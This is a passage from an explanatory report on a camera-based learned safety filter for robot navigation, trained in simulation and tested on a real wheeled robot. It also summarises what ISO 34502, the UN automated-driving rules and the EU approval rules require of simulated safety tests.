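Yoo and colleagues, in September 2026, took a different approach and trained a filter that works from colour images alone. It receives three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the action the policy proposes, and returns a corrected action. It learned by copying a teacher filter that had access to exact positions in simulation. For each obstacle, the teacher calculates

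h = v_x + λv_y² + μ

where v_x is the relative velocity along the line between the robot and the obstacle, v_y is the relative velocity across it, and λ and μ are positive numbers that depend on the clearance. For a person, the teacher subtracts a margin for uncertainty about where the person will walk next. In simulation, leaving out this margin raised the trained filter's collisions with people from 10.8% of runs to 15.3%.

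The training images were rendered from Gaussian splatting reconstructions of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library, with animated people added, rather than generated by a text-to-image or video model. Each place supplied about 1.5 million examples, and having the teacher correct other possible actions in the same situations increased this to 12 million.

Because hazards are rare, the teacher seldom needs to intervene, so a student could get a low error by passing every action through and ignoring the images. Yoo and colleagues therefore also trained the student to predict from the images alone whether a person was in view.

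They then tested the filter on a real wheeled robot in the same three places, with five people who were not in the training data. Three navigation policies each made ten runs per place without the filter and ten with it.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 of 90 | 62 of 90 |
| Hit a person | 29 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Hit something stationary | 22 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
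| Ran out of time | 2 of 90 | 9 of 90 |

These results are some of the best evidence so far that behaviour that protects people can transfer from simulated images to a real robot. Success and safety improved together because the unfiltered policies failed mostly by hitting things. But even with the filter, the robot hit a person in 11% of runs. If the 90 runs are independent, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

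Adding the filter didn't always improve clearance. Yoo and colleagues report the average of each run's smallest distance to an obstacle, counting failed runs as zero. Outdoors, for the policy trained by imitation, this average fell from 13 to 7 centimetres with the filter, even though twice as many runs avoided a collision. Among only the runs that reached the goal, the average was about 43 centimetres without the filter and 14 with it. Each group had at most five such runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

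The filter also has a visual gap. It relies on the same kind of camera image as the policy it supervises, so low sun or dark clothing could hide a person from both. If the policy and the filter each miss 10% of people and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person 1% of the time. If both fail on the same images, that rises to 10%, and the filter catches no one the policy misses.

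The trials are a weak test of whether the filter and the policies share errors. Two of the policies were trained in the same reconstructions as the filter, while the third, ViNT, was trained on real recordings. If faults in the reconstructions misled the filter and the first two policies in the same way, the filter should have helped ViNT more. But it reduced total collisions by about the same proportion, from 32 to 12 for the first two and from 19 to 7 for ViNT. These numbers are too small to rule out shared errors, and all three policies used the same camera. Yoo and colleagues also trained a separate filter for each place and left unfamiliar places to future work. A laser scanner or depth stop would still be worth having as a backup.

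### What standards and regulations require of virtual tests

The most detailed official rules on simulated safety tests concern road vehicles and don't apply to warehouse robots or robot arms. ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) is an international standard for testing automated driving on limited-access highways. Under it, a developer first sets safety test objectives, then identifies scenarios that contain risk factors, and assigns each test to a suitable platform, such as a simulator or a test track.

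An objective can be an upper limit on how often something dangerous happens. One of the standard's examples is that a critical hazardous behaviour does not occur during x hours of test operation. As with trials, if no such event occurs in x hours, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/x per hour, so 3,000 hours without one would support a limit of one per 1,000 hours. An objective can also be a comparison with a competent and careful human driver.

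ISO 34502 covers the qualification of virtual test platforms in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The standard leaves faults specific to one system, such as a learned classifier's failure to recognise an object, out of its scenario analysis and refers developers to other standards for them. A policy that misreads real images because it trained on generated ones would have this kind of fault, so passing a catalogue of scenarios in simulation would not rule it out.

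The United Nations vehicle forum approved global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. They must also show that the vehicle is safe through track tests and real-world trials as well as simulation. After the vehicle goes on sale, they must keep monitoring and reporting on its performance.

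The rules exist in two legal forms. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles. United Nations (2026), a formal notice dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. It will therefore not be in force before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the new rules to apply within about a month. The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each signatory is expected to start its own national process to adopt all or part of this regulation, but can decline if it gives reasons.

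According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. This approach leaves room for new kinds of simulator, including generative ones, but it also depends heavily on how critically the assessor reads the argument.

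A June 2026 amendment proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. For a simulator that uses a video model, a complete list of limitations would include how often the model removes, adds or redraws a pedestrian. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an explanatory text, proposed by the European Commission, that would let authorities also run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability.

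The European Union has rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Their preamble, on the legal database EUR-Lex, calls for criteria to assess manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026.

Work on the UN rules continues. In November 2026 the forum's working party submitted a guidance document on test environments and the structure of safety cases. The plans for a second phase include further work on the credibility of tests. Japan has asked the group to consider whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need separate requirements. In its paper, Japan points out that with such systems it is hard to reproduce a decision or trace the cause of an accident.
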